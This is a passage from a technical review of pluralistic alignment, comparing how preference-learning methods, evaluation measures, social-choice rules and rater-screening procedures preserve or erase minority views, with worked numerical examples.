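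In the main test with language models, the researchers simulated two types of user, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest answer, and removed the pairs on which they agreed. With Llama-2-7B, variational preference learning predicted a user's choice 76.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an ordinary reward model and 49.5% for distributional preference learning. The ordinary model was bound to score close to 50%, because it gives each answer a single score and the two types of user always disagreed. With four types of user and the much smaller GPT-2, accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the ordinary model. Human users are less consistent than these simulated ones, and the method relies on accurate answers to the initial questions.

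Suppose a model in the running example asks each user three questions on which the two groups differ, and users give their own group's answer 90% of the time. One answer on the dissenters' side raises the probability that a user is a dissenter from 20% to 69%, and a second raises it to 95%. If the model then answers for the more likely group after all three questions, 97% of dissenters will get B and 97% of majority users will get A, compared with 20% and 80% under pooled training with β at 1. Choosing the most informative questions can reduce the number needed. In a simulated navigation task, it achieved the same performance with half as many.

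### A consensus weight inside a pluralistic method

The aim of preserving minority views does not guarantee that a method's formula will do so. Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describe a method that they say preserves minority preferences better than its competitors. It has four main steps:

1. Turn each rating into a low, middle and high value, to allow for vagueness. "A is clearly better" becomes 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, a tie becomes 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and "B is clearly better" becomes 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2.
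2. Estimate the consensus by starting from the median rating and repeatedly averaging, with less weight on ratings that are further away.
3. Sort the K raters from closest to the consensus to furthest from it. Give the rater in position k a weight of Q(k/K) − Q((k − 1)/K), where Q(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5))).
4. Use the weighted average of the ratings as a soft label for DPO.

If raters judge several criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, the method also gives more weight to the criteria on which they agree.

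In the running example, suppose every rater calls their preferred answer clearly better. The consensus is then the majority's view, and the dissenters take the last 20 positions. Q rises steeply in the middle and levels off at both ends, so those 20 positions hold only about 4% of the weight. The dissenters' retained weight is 0.21, lower than the 0.29 from cutting each of their labels to a quarter of its weight. The soft label gives B about 14%, compared with 26% if all ratings counted equally. One dissenter among five raters also gets 4% of the weight.

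The experiments show that the method learns which questions are contested. After training on MultiPref, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the preferred answer in 90% of the pairs on which raters agreed, compared with 79.5% for DPO. Given one disputed pair and one undisputed pair, it was less certain about the disputed one 81% of the time, compared with 75% for DPO and 73% for the model before any preference training. The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* did slightly worse than chance on a similar test.

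The evidence on minority views is weaker. Pan and colleagues scored each model on disputed pairs by how close its predictions came to 50%, with 1 as the best score. FGD-Align scored 0.921 and DPO 0.900, but the model before preference training already scored 0.920. The measure also favors predictions near 50% even when raters split unevenly. If raters split 80/20 on a pair, a model that predicts the split correctly scores 0.70, while one that predicts 50% scores 1.

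### What recent studies measure

Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects that were public by October 14, 2026. Only 29 both pursued one of the three aims and specified whose views the model should represent. Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization is among the 29 because its test compared reward models with the choices of raters in named countries. The 29 do not include distributional preference learning, variational preference learning or FGD-Align.

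Only four of the 29 tested Overton pluralism, and all four used a whole population as the reference. None checked whether a model's replies cover the views held within a particular country or subgroup, so there is little evidence on whether this approach represents minority views. One of the four, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), trains a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a separate model for each community and another to summarize their outputs, so the summary omits any community without its own model.

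The survey recommends two measures for this aim. Coverage is the share of people's views that the reply includes, and validity is the share of views in the reply that people hold. In the running example, a reply that gives only A has 50% coverage and 100% validity. One that gives A, B and two views that nobody holds has 100% coverage and 50% validity. A developer who measured only coverage could improve the score by having the model invent opinions.

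Tests of distributional pluralism can also miss the loss of a small group's view. Suppose 70% of people choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, and a model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Only 10% of the responses have shifted, so the match looks close, but the model never expresses the view of one person in ten. Wu and Bodhwani therefore suggest checking separately for answers that have disappeared.

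### Errors, small samples, stereotypes and isolation

One objection is that a model trained to represent disagreement will also repeat harmful opinions. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a distributional model will express a harmful view as often as the population does, and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. Someone then has to decide what is reasonable. Requiring support from 25% of raters would exclude answer B in the running example, while requiring only 1% would let a handful of careless or malicious raters add an answer. Presenting weakly supported views beside widely supported ones can also create false balance, which a model could reduce by stating how much support each view has.

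These methods also need more information about each rater, which is a serious obstacle for small groups. If 20 members of a group answer a question and 20% choose B, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. With 500 members, it is about 3.5 points. Dividing people by age, gender and religion at once often produces groups too small to measure reliably. Wu and Bodhwani recommend sharing information between related groups and stating the assumptions that justify doing so.

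Sometimes a little more information per rater is enough. Retests, for example, can help separate firm views from guesses. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of types in a population. That result assumes enough raters to estimate the mix accurately, so small samples remain a problem.

A model that adapts its replies to a user's group can also stereotype. When told a user's nationality, it may exaggerate the views common in that country, and a developer can easily mistake the changed reply for a more accurate one. To detect this, the developer can measure whether the change brings the model's answers closer to those of real members of the group. Questions on which groups agree are a useful check, because any difference between groups in the model's answers is then an error. Jury learning and variational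 preference learning reduce the risk by modeling individual raters' choices instead of group labels.

Learning from individuals raises a different worry, that personal assistants will keep people in their existing views. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied this in a mathematical model. Each assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V. At every step the estimate moves towards the user, and the user moves towards the estimate:

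new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

new V = V + α × (M − V) + other influences

With λ at 0.1, the estimate takes seven steps to cover half the distance to a changed view, even if the user does not move back. In the simulations, a strong, constant pull from the assistant could leave people with outdated values when circumstances changed. This pull is an assumption of the model, not a measured effect, though Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. A reasonable precaution is to personalize responses on matters of taste but show every user the range of views on contested questions.

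### When one answer must serve everyone

Some decisions cannot vary by user. For instance, a developer has to choose one rule about when a model refuses dangerous requests, and showing both views does not settle which rule to apply. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, offers several ways to choose that differ in how they treat minorities.

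In the earlier rankings, the majority prefers A to C to B and the dissenters prefer C to B to A. Suppose each of the 80 majority raters values A at 3, C at 2 and B at 0, while each of the 20 dissenters values C at 2, B at 1 and A at 0.2.

| Rule | How it chooses | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda (pooled training) | Highest average share of raters who prefer the answer | A, or C if B appears in four versions |
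| Copeland | Most majority wins in head-to-head contests | A |
| Maximal lottery | A mix of answers that no other mix beats on average | A |
| Average benefit | Highest average value | A (2.44, against 2 for C) |
| Nash welfare | Highest product of everyone's values | C |
| Worst-off group | Highest value for the group that gets least | C |

According to Halpern and colleagues, developers who take a majority vote on each pair before training end up with the Copeland rule. A maximal lottery spreads its choices over several answers if majority preferences form a cycle, such as when most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always selects it and the dissenters get nothing. Among rules that use only anonymous comparisons, maximal lotteries have essentially the smallest worst-case loss of average benefit, but this doesn't guarantee anything to a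 particular group within the population.

Nash welfare and the worst-off rule select the compromise because A is worth so little to the dissenters. Both rules require information about how strongly people feel, which standard preference labels do not contain. Choosing between the rules is also a moral decision. Learning more about people's preferences can show how much each group would lose under each rule, but the developer, or whoever has the authority, must still decide how much a small group's large loss should count.

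Raters may also misreport their preferences to influence the result. In the example with four versions of B, C wins under Borda. If the 80 majority raters falsely ranked C last, its Borda count would fall from 0.84 to 0.2 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training gives raters this incentive. A rater who followed the strategy consistently would pass a retest, so screening for careless raters would not catch the false rankings.

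### Screening each rater and keeping the disagreement

Developers can remove careless work without penalizing unusual views. They first check each rater's answers against that rater's own earlier answers and against test questions that have one clear answer. They then give equal weight to the labels of everyone who passes, however much those raters disagree.

Suppose 20 people who click at random join the 100 raters in the running example. A now has 90 labels and B has 30, so B's share is 25%. The table compares two ways of removing 20 raters, assuming every prompt splits the raters this way.

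| Screening rule | Who goes | Labels left for A | Labels left for B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| Least agreement with other raters | The 20 dissenters | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Least agreement with their own earlier answers | The 20 random clickers | 80 | 20 | 20% |

If raters are screened by their agreement with others, every remaining label for B comes from someone who clicked at random. Screening by self-consistency recovers the true split, though in practice it will still remove some people with weak preferences and keep some careless but consistent raters.

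Repeated questions can also correct for the occasional slips of raters who pass. If people accidentally reverse 5% of their answers, their first and second answers to the same question will match 90.5% of the time. A developer who observes that rate can work backwards to the 5%. If 20% of the labels favor B, the share of people who really prefer B is then

(0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 16.7%

This is the correction robust DPO makes, except that the flip rate is measured from the raters' own behavior rather than assumed. If the developer had assumed a rate of 20%, the correction would have erased the minority. The calculation requires that slips be equally likely on every prompt and that raters not just remember what they clicked the first time.

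Ali and colleagues used a procedure of this kind in their toxicity experiment, but they applied the same exclusions to all five training sets, so their results do not show what the screening contributed. Ivey and colleagues' simulations are more informative about combining the two steps because they included both random labels and real disagreement between groups. However, the simulations scored raters against others in their own group, so someone who dissents within the group could still look unreliable. A self-consistency check avoids that comparison.

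Researchers could test the combined procedure on preference data using the design proposed earlier for quality rules, comparing labels screened by self-consistency with an equal number screened by agreement with other raters. They could also add a known number of raters who click at random, then measure how many of them and how many sincere dissenters each screen removes.
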